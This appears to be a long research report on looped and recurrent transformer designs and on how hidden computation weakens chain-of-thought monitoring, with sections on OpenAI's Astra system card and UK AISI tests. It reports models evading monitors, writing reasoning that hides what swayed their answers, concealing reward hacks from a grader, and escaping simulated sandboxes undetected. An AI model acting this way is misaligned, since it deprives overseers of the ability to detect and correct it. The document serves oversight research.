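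A model may use far less than the full capacity of its carried state. Training rewards it only for storing information that improves later predictions, and much of what the state contains may concern a token that the model is about to write anyway. Wang and colleagues also added small random noise to the carried state during training, so their model couldn't rely on the least significant digits of the state's values.

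The measured benefits are small. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, where fewer is better. Carrying a state lowered this from 0.767 to 0.752 for a 20-layer model. If a token averages four bytes, the state made tokens about 0.06 bits easier to predict on average. This average doesn't show how much information the state held, and it could hide a larger benefit on a few difficult tokens.

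### Continuous thoughts

Carrying the state for only a few steps limits the sequential computation needed in training. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this with COCONUT in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After reading a question, the model uses its final hidden state as the next input in place of a token. It does this for a fixed number of steps, called "continuous thoughts", and then returns to writing text.

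The model learned this in stages, starting with ordinary written solutions. Each later stage replaced one more written step, beginning with the first, with one or more continuous thoughts. The training loss measured only how well the model predicted the text after the thoughts, so the thoughts didn't have to encode the sentences they replaced. Training with n thoughts took n + 1 sequential forward passes, which Hao and colleagues acknowledged were hard to parallelize.

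The researchers tested COCONUT with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on logic problems with at most six reasoning steps. On problems that required searching through many paths, COCONUT was more accurate than written reasoning and produced far fewer tokens. When the researchers made it return to text early, they found signs that one thought could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written solution tends to commit to one path.

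Later methods mostly changed how the model learns its thoughts. CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in text, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes versions of both CODI and COCONUT with up to 4 billion parameters. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two more variants. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model supplies the thoughts and the main model's weights stay fixed. Soft Thinking feeds back a probability-weighted blend of possible tokens. These methods were all meant for short stretches of reasoning, so none shows that training can handle a hidden chain thousands of tokens long.

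### A fully sequential proposal

In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang (2026) proposes carrying the state through every token of the prompt and the answer, with no shortcuts in training. The first 48 layers, the encoder, can process known text in parallel. The next 48, the decoder, have to take the tokens in order because each token's decoder pass starts from the previous token's final state. After t tokens, the state has passed through 48t decoder layers, or 4.8 million for a text of 100,000 tokens.

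Training also follows the whole path backward, a procedure known as backpropagation through time. The earlier calculation, which gave two years of delays for a 32-layer model, gives three years for 48 layers. Zhang suggests processing many texts together and reusing weights to keep the chips busy, but this doesn't shorten the chain for any one text. Zhang presents no evidence that the design works, and writes that gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established".

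### Replacing thousands of steps with three passes

Microsoft researchers have had more success with an approximation. Suppose a training text contains the tokens A, B, C and D. The first pass is an ordinary forward pass. In the second, B receives A's state from the end of the first pass, C receives B's, and D receives C's. All three states already exist, so the chip can process the tokens in parallel. A third pass repeats this with the states from the second. Each pass after the first extends the chain by one token, so k passes train the model to use carried states over k − 1 tokens.

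The Latent Recurrent Transformer (LRT) uses a version of this method. Its developers compared it with exact sequential training on small models and texts of 256 tokens. The approximation needed three or four sequential stages instead of 256 and achieved 75% to 88% of the improvement from exact training. They also tried passing the state on only once every 64 or 256 tokens, similar to the "coarse recurrence" that Mozer and colleagues recommend, which takes less compute but gave almost no benefit.

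Wang and colleagues tested the idea on the most text, training models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. They used ordinary training for the first 75% of each of their larger runs and added extra passes only near the end. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable once the state was carried further than in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this, and the state then remained stable for 1,000 passes.

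After further training as an assistant, one of the models trained on 400 billion tokens solved 70.7% of the school math problems in GSM8K with the carried state and 68.1% without it. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. The recurrent model's extra passes took as much arithmetic as training on another 200 billion tokens, so its advantage over an ordinary model is probably smaller with equal training compute than with equal text.

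The carried state sometimes shortened the written reasoning, as one would expect if the state did some of that reasoning. The effect was weaker after the assistant training, or when the prompt included worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions, written by ordinary models, taught the model to spell out its reasoning again. Training the model on its own answers might shorten the reasoning again.

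They also tested whether parallel passes could reproduce states that the model had computed one token at a time. On four math answers averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cached keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Three passes through the stack could therefore do nearly everything the hidden chain did on these answers, even though the chain was in principle hundreds of passes long. A model trained to use longer chains might behave differently.

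### Trading depth for time

In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) asked whether extra computation is better used for more layers or for more recurrent steps. They inserted a hidden "thought token" after each ordinary token. The model sends its state through the same layers again, then uses the result both to predict the next token and to start processing that token. The table shows results for the larger of two mixture-of-experts models, which has 20 layers and 1.3 billion parameters, except that decoding times are averaged over both models.

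| Design | Parameters | Decoding time | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 1× | 1× | 0.788 |
| Ordinary, 40 layers | 1.94× | 2.0× | 0.767 |
| Two loops | 1× | 2.0× | 0.774 |
| Four loops | 1× | 3.9× | 0.764 |
| Carried state, no thought tokens | 1.05× | 1.1× | 0.762 |
| Carried state, one thought token | 1.05× | 2.3× | 0.742 |
| Carried state, 40 layers | 2.04× | 2.2× | 0.741 |

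Carrying the state gave slightly better predictions than running four loops, in less than a third of the time. One thought token gave 95% of the benefit of doubling the recurrent model's layers, and 83% in the smaller model. Cutting the link from the thought token to the next ordinary token worsened the smaller model's score from 0.783 to 0.792, so much of the gain depended on carrying the state across tokens.

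These models were all trained on the same text, but their training took different amounts of arithmetic. When arithmetic was matched, at the largest budget for the smaller model size, the thought-token model scored 0.718, a two-loop model scored 0.729, and an ordinary model with twice the layers scored 0.717. The thought-token model had about half as many parameters as the ordinary model and was trained on half as much text. It would suit a developer short of memory or fresh training text more than one with plenty of both.

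LRT's advantage disappears when models are compared at equal training time. On eight H100s, a training step for LRT took almost three times as long as an ordinary one, although it needed only about twice the arithmetic. With 24 layers, LRT scored 0.695 after training on 40 tokens per parameter. An ordinary model scored 0.694 after 120 tokens per parameter, which would take about the same time. Better software could restore the advantage if it brought LRT's step time closer to twice that of an ordinary model. None of these experiments measured reasoning by the thought-token models. Adding more thought tokens than a model had trained with made its predictions worse.

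### Solving for every state at once

The older style of recurrence, in which each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, allows a more exact shortcut. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, treat all the states in a text as unknowns in one system of equations, h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>). They start with a guess for every state and improve all the guesses together by Newton's method, which replaces each curved function with a straight-line approximation near the current guess. The correction δ<sub>t</sub> to each state then follows

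δ<sub>t</sub> = J<sub>t</sub>δ<sub>t−1</sub> + r<sub>t</sub>

Here r<sub>t</sub> is how far the current guess is from satisfying the equation. J<sub>t</sub>, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each number in the new state responds to each number in the old one. This recurrence is linear, so a chip can combine its steps in pairs, which takes 17 rounds for 100,000 tokens. The method then recalculates J and r and repeats. Three iterations were enough for all the models in the study, so 100,000 tokens would take 51 rounds instead of 100,000 steps. The backward pass is already linear, so it needs no repetition.

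Danieli and colleagues at Apple report speedups of up to 665 times over a simple sequential program. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of two classic recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM. These had perplexities of 9.19 and 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size and 8.62 for Mamba2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

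To reach this speed, Danieli and colleagues redesigned the networks so that each number in a layer's state depends directly only on its own previous value. For a state of 8,000 numbers, this leaves J with 8,000 nonzero entries. An unrestricted J would have 64 million entries and take up 128 MB at two bytes per entry, or 12.8 TB per layer for a 100,000-token text. The numbers still mix in the feed-forward steps between layers.

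Newer methods try to loosen this restriction. *Parallel Broyden Methods for Efficiently Evaluating Nonlinear State Space Models* (2026) approximates each J by its diagonal plus a small correction of rank m. Combining two steps then takes on the order of 8,000 × m² operations instead of 8,000³, a million times fewer when m = 8. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) combines Newton's method with the chunked training used for DeltaNet.

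### When parallel solving fails

Newton's method always reaches the exact answer eventually, but it may need as many repetitions as there are tokens. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, showed that the number depends on whether the network forgets small disturbances or amplifies them. They measure this by the largest Lyapunov exponent,

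λ = lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) log ‖J<sub>T</sub> ⋯ J<sub>2</sub>J<sub>1</sub>‖

If λ is −0.1, a small error shrinks about 22,000-fold over 100 tokens. If λ is 0.1, the error grows by the same factor, so a slightly wrong early guess ruins all the later ones. Gonzalez and colleagues proved that when λ is negative, parallel computation takes at most on the order of (log T)² time for T tokens. When λ is positive, as in chaotic systems such as the weather, parallel computation converges too slowly to be useful.

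This limits what a model trained in parallel can do with its hidden state. If a few parallel rounds can reproduce a computation, it isn't inherently serial. The solver would presumably fail, for example, on a network that repeatedly squared a number in its state. The limit is only partly reassuring for overseers, because a computation that can be reproduced in parallel can still contain reasoning they would want to read.

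### What linear recurrences give up

Linear recurrences avoid the problem because one round of pairing solves them exactly. In exchange, each update can depend on the new token but can't change form based on what the state already contains.

Parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, shows a limit of Mamba's memory. A recurrent network can solve it by storing +1 or −1 and flipping the sign each time it reads a one. Mamba multiplies its memory by factors between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a stored number but can't flip its sign. In single-layer tests by Danieli and colleagues, Mamba2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing, while the GRU and LSTM scored 100%. Mozer and colleagues note that DeltaNet can track more kinds of change if its updates can use negative factors, and it can still train in parallel.

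The lost ability doesn't seem to matter much for ordinary text. Mamba2 had the lowest perplexity of the four 7-billion-parameter models and did best on most of the standard tests. So developers have little evidence so far that nonlinear recurrence is worth its extra difficulty in general language modeling.

### How a shared cache can remove the limit on a looped model

If a looped model's loops share a KV cache, the model can gain a form of token-to-token recurrence without any new connection between its layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, describes a cache with a fixed number of slots per token. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored.

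The simplest example is a one-layer block that runs four times with a single slot per token. Each loop computes its keys and values from the state it receives, so the entry that remains after loop 4 reflects three completed passes. The next token reads that entry in its first loop, so its state is four passes deep after one loop and seven after four.

| Token | Depth of the entry it reads from the previous token | Depth after loops 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
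|---|---|---|
| First | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second | 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Third | 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 1,000th | 2,997 | 2,998, 2,999, 3,000, 3,001 |

With the shared cache, each token adds three passes to the depth, which would never exceed four passes if the caches were separate. In Huginn's four-layer block, three passes would be 12 layer steps per token. The path also exists with 16 cache slots if the model runs more than 16 loops.

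Huginn's developers describe an even more direct link, in which the model can start each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This reduced the number of loops it needed by one or two on average and required no further training. Sharing the cache also didn't lower Huginn's score on a conversation test. An operator could therefore lengthen the hidden chain by changing only the software that runs a model, and an evaluator who knew only the weights and the loop count would calculate the wrong limit on the chain's length.

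Parallel training gives a model little chance to learn to use this path, because all the tokens go through loop 1 together, before any loop-4 results exist. Adding a shared cache only at decoding may do no more than reduce memory use. Training with the shared cache in place, perhaps through reinforcement learning, could teach the model to use the path.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the token choices in good answers more likely. Every kind of model writes answers sequentially, so carrying a hidden state adds little time at that stage. Once an answer is finished, an ordinary transformer can recalculate the probability of every token, and the gradients (how each weight should change), in parallel. But in a recurrent model, each token's probability also depends on the hidden state that the current weights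 would have produced, which in turn depends on all the earlier states.

The exact calculation has to go through the answer's tokens in order. Zhang recommends this, and repeating it in full whenever the weights change. Wang and colleagues discuss two faster options but tested neither in reinforcement learning. The first is to save the hidden states from when the model wrote the answer and reuse them, but these become outdated as the weights change. Training also treats the saved states as constants, so the model learns to read its hidden state better but gets no direct signal about what to store there. The second option is to run a few parallel passes, which carry that signal back over only a few tokens.

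The LRT researchers ran a small reinforcement learning experiment, using the saved states as a starting point for parallel passes. On GSM8K, LRT solved 14% of problems on the first try, compared with 12% without the saved states and 7% for an ordinary transformer. With 16 tries, it solved 50%, compared with 41% and 38%, respectively. The low scores show that these models were weak. LRT was also better than the transformer before reinforcement learning, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

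Exact recurrent training adds proportionally much less delay in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Suppose a 32-layer model writes a 10,000-token answer with a delay of 10 µs per layer. Writing the answer takes 3.2 seconds for either a transformer or a recurrent model. The forward and backward passes for training then add less than a millisecond for the transformer and 6.4 seconds for the recurrent model. The recurrent model's total delay is three times the transformer's, compared with 10,000 times in pretraining on texts of that length. A developer could therefore pretrain with a few parallel passes and use exact recurrence only for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also rewards a correct final answer without requiring particular written steps, so it could teach a model to use much longer hidden chains than it learned in pretraining.

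## Recurrence in deployed models and its effect on reading their reasoning

Small experiments can show how loops and carried states affect a model, but not whether a leading developer finds them worth using in a product or whether using them makes the model harder to oversee. The best available case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company and outside researchers disagree about how much of the difference is due to looping.

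### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

Shortly before Astra's release on September 3, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique, recurrent depth or looping, that had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had used looping in part of the model. He also gave cost as a motive, since looping can reduce the computation each prompt requires.

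An extra loop adds arithmetic to every token, and looped models have usually done worse than ordinary ones that do the same amount of arithmetic. Looping could still make a prompt cheaper, because a looped model takes up less memory than an ordinary model that executes as many layers, and it may write fewer tokens, as Nvidia's Koi-4B did.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on September 2. According to the translation in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he said the computation-graph depth of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This depth is the number of computing steps that must run in sequence between input and output. Kahn adds that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

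| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra loops part of its layers | press reports, and OpenAI researchers' remarks that they had limited the looping |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| Looping improved Astra's performance | The Information |
| Looping made Astra cheaper to run | Kahn's account of what the method can do, not a measurement |

Pachocki's statement omits the loop count, the size of the looped block, and whether the loops share a KV cache. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

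A factor of two still leaves room for substantial looping. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) find in *Computational depth is all you need* that leading models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years ago. If GPT-4 also had 100, Astra could execute up to 200 layers per token. A model with 100 stored layers could reach that limit by running 50 of them three times and the other 50 once, and a model with 50 stored layers could reach it by running all of them four times.

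The comparison with GPT-4 is also of little use for judging how Astra differs from Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. It is also unclear from the statement whether Pachocki was counting the depth of one forward pass or opaque serial depth. The two would be very different if Astra's loops shared a cache, because opaque serial depth could then grow with the length of the text while the depth of each pass stayed the same.

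Astra shows that limited looping doesn't require new hardware. OpenAI released it before Nvidia's Rubin Ultra or Feynman chips existed, so at least one leading developer considered some looping worthwhile on 2026 hardware. This fits the training experiments, in which the second loop brought most of the benefit. It's unclear how much OpenAI gained from looping, because Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, including its pretraining data and reinforcement learning. Astra also doesn't show that a much deeper loop, or a state carried between tokens, would be worthwhile.

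Some researchers expect the incentive to build deeper models to grow. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that greater computational depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and they project a factor of 3.1 at 10<sup>26</sup>. This projection is very uncertain because it extends a trend from small experiments to budgets a million times larger. They also consider chain of thought a poor way to add serial steps, partly because the model has to turn its state into language at every token.

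Other looped models are mostly small or experimental. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a review by machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka covers the open-weight Nanbeige4.2-3B, ByteDance's Ouro and Google's Mixture-of-Recursions. Kimi-K3 is much larger, but its recurrence is linear. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra may well share its predecessor's design, but most of the public evidence about it concerns its behavior.

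### How OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, devotes a chapter to monitorability. The tests come from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI gave Astra a task, then asked a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about how Astra behaved. The monitor had plenty of time to reason, and a grader checked its answer against the truth.

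| Kind of test | Example | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | researchers add a hint to the prompt | Did the hint influence the answer? |
| Process | a math problem that only certain theorems can solve | Which steps did the model take? |
| Outcome-property | a coding task that the model can pass by cheating | Did the model cheat? |

The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

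g-mean² = (share of true cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

In the main tests, nobody asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI ran the tests at several levels of reasoning effort, compared the two models at similar text lengths, and varied what the monitor could read.

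| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| chain of thought only | lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains of thought |
| actions and final answers only | higher |
| everything | lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol, it scored lower on almost every test.

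When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap in monitorability largely closed on three tests, which involved secret side tasks, coding problems with no honest solution, and health questions with missing evidence. But Astra remained harder to monitor on a test of destructive actions and on one in which a patient's opinion might sway its medical answers. In these two tests, the information researchers added shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that information.

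Short chains of thought also differed in wording on the impossible coding problems. Sol's tended to describe a workaround openly as bypassing the rules, while Astra's often described it as ordinary code organization. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Most of the gap on this test came from the monitor's threshold for separating guilty from innocent cases.

Looping could explain shorter chains of thought, because a model that does more work internally needs to write less. It is harder to see why looping would make a model give a misleading account of its reasons, which seems more likely to come from training.

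Astra's better scores on actions are only partly encouraging. On some tests, Astra acknowledged more often in its final answers that a hint had influenced them. But on the test with secret side tasks, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skillfully.

OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI had warned that a model that can reshape its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored could appear safer than it is. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

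One of OpenAI's examples suggests that a model's ability to control its chain of thought depends on how much it can work out without writing it down. Researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a quiet, sunlit room and still answered correctly. It could write whatever it was told to because it didn't need the text to find the answer.

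Astra sometimes evaded detection when OpenAI instructed it to, especially against monitors that could read only its chain of thought. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning, so it is important to measure how difficult those tasks can be.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the decline but adds that Astra is better behaved than Sol. Part of the evidence comes from simulated coding work, in which a monitor that judged misbehavior by reading the chain of thought flagged serious cases in 34 of 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, some of the drop may reflect missed cases. Missed cases can't easily explain every improvement, though. In a test with decoy systems that the model was supposed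 to leave alone, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at its highest effort and Astra in none, and such attacks are visible in a model's actions.

The trend continued with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### The UK institute's results

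The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found a similar pattern across several models. On December 2, 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

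The result most relevant to looping comes from math problems that models had to answer without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had previously tested got past problems of about 6 minutes. OpenAI likewise found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning, including some that required an immediate number as the answer, so the model couldn't put its working in the answer.

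The minutes measure difficulty for people and don't translate into a number of computing steps. A problem might take a student 40 minutes because it involves long arithmetic that a model can do largely in parallel, or because it needs a theorem that the model has memorized. Still, a sevenfold increase means a task now has to be considerably harder before Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument applies.

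AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they would do this without being asked.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach and do, while the monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off, but it still refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by a code name,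 had a rate of 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

That monitor never read any reasoning, so hidden depth can't have misled it directly. Developers could therefore keep their models shallow and still lose some ability to oversee them. AISI considers monitoring useful but, as 凤凰网 reports, sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Whether capability or looping drives the decline

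OpenAI published its own study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on November 10, 2026 (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It uses two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves tasks without a chain of thought (CoT), and controllability is how well it can shape its chain of thought on request. A rise in either suggests that the model is harder to monitor, although the researchers call both proxies imperfect.

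| Proxy | What raised it in OpenAI's study |
|---|---|
| No-CoT capability | lower perplexity of the base model, and some architectural changes |
| Controllability | reinforcement learning, and training on text written by models |

The base model is the model after pretraining. The study's summary thus lists architecture as one cause of better hidden reasoning, but it doesn't quantify how much of the improvement comes from architecture. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

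This differs a little from what OpenAI emphasized in September. Kahn reports that Pachocki then expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture didn't account for the change in controllability. The two accounts are compatible because the September claim in the card was about controllability, while the November finding about architecture is about no-CoT capability. But OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability rose together with its no-CoT capability. If looping improved Astra's hidden reasoning, it may have indirectly made the chain of thought easier to control, because a model that relies less on its chain of thought can more freely use that text for something else.

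OpenAI's other data support the view that capability matters most. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives perplexity figures for the company's base models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then start improving again with GPT-5.3 and improve greatly by GPT-6.2. So Astra's hidden reasoning improved in the same period as OpenAI's pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern in the perplexity figures is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used little test text.

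Pretraining can improve hidden reasoning without adding depth. A better-trained model may have memorized more results, use fewer steps to reach an answer, or do more of the work in parallel. GPT-4 could probably have learned to reason much better with the same layers.

The factor of two gives a rough idea of how much looping could have contributed. Suppose the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing, measured in student minutes, grows in proportion to the model's depth. Doubling the depth would then raise it from 6 minutes to 12, leaving a factor of 3.3 unexplained. If Astra were four times as deep as the earlier models, the maximum consistent with Pachocki's figures, depth would account for 24 minutes and leave a factor of 1.7. The actual growth may be faster or slower than proportional. On problems with a shortcut, like the shuffled cups, a few more layers can double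 the length of the problem a model can handle, while on many others extra depth may not help at all.

The best evidence for a separate effect of looping comes from comparing models at the same perplexity. draganover shows that base models with lower perplexity reliably do more without written reasoning, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can add to this. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an automated satirical digest of that post, gives the figures. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which made the model appear to follow the trend. With Astra left out of the fit, it lay about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra lay about 8 above it on another. These numbers deserve caution because they are secondhand and come from a source that doesn't aim to be reliable.

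If they are right, Astra reasons better without text than its perplexity alone would predict. Looping is a plausible cause, since earlier comparisons found that looped models do relatively better on reasoning than on knowledge. The standard deviation here measures how widely the older models scatter around the line, so a gap of 6.6 standard deviations indicates that Astra's position is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. Any other change OpenAI made between Sol and Astra could also have moved the model off the line.

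In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) was unconvinced by the rumor that Astra's design hides its reasoning. According to the summary by 机器之心, he thinks a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. His example is the GPT-5.6 family, in which the smaller Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. He accepts that Astra's monitorability has declined but sees no evidence that looping is the cause.

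Raschka is right that a shorter chain of thought doesn't prove that a model reasons in secret, because text that consists of errors and corrections can disappear without hidden computation replacing it. But the comparison between Luna and Sol is weaker than it looks. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna even though nobody complained. The overseer has less to read whether the text is shorter because of skill or because of loops.

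Nvidia's looped models allow a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with different numbers of loops. Koi-4B and Dory both produced less text when they looped more, although most of Dory's reduction came from finishing tasks in fewer turns. More loops can therefore shorten the text without any change in training, at least in models with 4 billion parameters. Running Guan and colleagues' tests on such a model at each loop count would show whether its monitorability also falls, and whether it falls by more than would be expected from the shorter text alone.

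Training methods can make reasoning less informative in any architecture. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that Gemini models in general do so better than OpenAI's. It also quotes Google's account of a small training run in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) rose by 26%, while words associated with cheating fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout.

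OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. But Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI was still looking for the reason when it published the card.

Better pretraining probably explains more of Astra's hidden ability than looping does, and training probably explains most of its control over its text. Looping probably contributed something to the hidden ability, since OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes have this effect. OpenAI could measure how much looping contributed by training a looped and an unlooped model to the same perplexity and testing both.

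### Smaller models that write more

Developers can use the link between length and monitorability to make reasoning easier to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* presents the same tests as Guan and colleagues and considers how monitorability changes with model size and the amount of reasoning. A developer can often get the same performance from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. Guan and colleagues found that the second option is easier to monitor but generally takes more total computation.

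A small model that writes 80% more tokens than a large one, as Luna does compared with Sol, needs less arithmetic overall only if each of its tokens takes less than 56% as much arithmetic as the large model's. Longer texts also mean larger KV caches and longer waits.

Low-latency chips would shorten the wait. At the speed of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a user would barely notice if a model wrote twice as much. A small model is also more likely to fit entirely in SRAM, where a written step takes about as long as a hidden one. The same hardware could make the more readable option practical.

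Looping puts more computation into each token and may reduce the number of tokens a model writes. A developer that chose loops for speed would give up some of the text that monitoring relies on, even if the model performed equally well. Oversight would suffer most on moderately difficult tasks, which an unlooped model would have to work through in writing but a looped one could do internally. On very hard tasks, both would still have to write out their reasoning.

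### Reading internal states instead

If less reasoning passes through text, overseers could try to read it from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs. An activation monitor is typically a small classifier that developers train to recognize patterns in these numbers, such as those that accompany deception. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, and draganover notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

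Looping a block a few times shouldn't make a model's reasoning much harder to read than it already is. The block produces a state of the same size and in the same place on every loop, so a monitor can inspect it each time. But a pattern that indicates deception after the first loop may mean something else after the third, so developers would have to check the monitor at each loop count they planned to use.

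A simple way to translate a state into words is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from partway through the stack. Vegesna and Dahal write it as

q<sub>ℓ</sub> = softmax(LayerNorm[h<sub>ℓ</sub>] W<sub>U</sub>)

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the state after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, W<sub>U</sub> is the table that converts a state into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the model's prediction as it would stand if the computation stopped there. Vegesna and Dahal use it to find the layer at which the prediction comes close to its final form, and they found this a useful measure of how much of its depth a model actually uses.

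Models such as Koi and Dory make this kind of reading easy because they are trained to produce an answer after any number of loops from one to four. An overseer could run the output step after every loop and watch the prediction change. But most of the improvement comes with the second loop, so the overseer would often see the prediction settle early without learning how the model reached it. The method also shows only predictions of the next token, so an intermediate result that the model needs but won't write might not show up at all.

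Hao and colleagues had some success reading COCONUT's continuous thoughts. When they made the model return to text early, they could interpret the words it produced because the logic problems were small and they knew all the possible steps in advance. An overseer of a general-purpose model wouldn't have a list of possible steps, and a model that carried its state through thousands of tokens would produce far more states than anyone could check this way.

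Instead of reading the hidden states, developers could train a model to put more of its reasoning back into text. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y. They measure this by mutual information, which in its standard form is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

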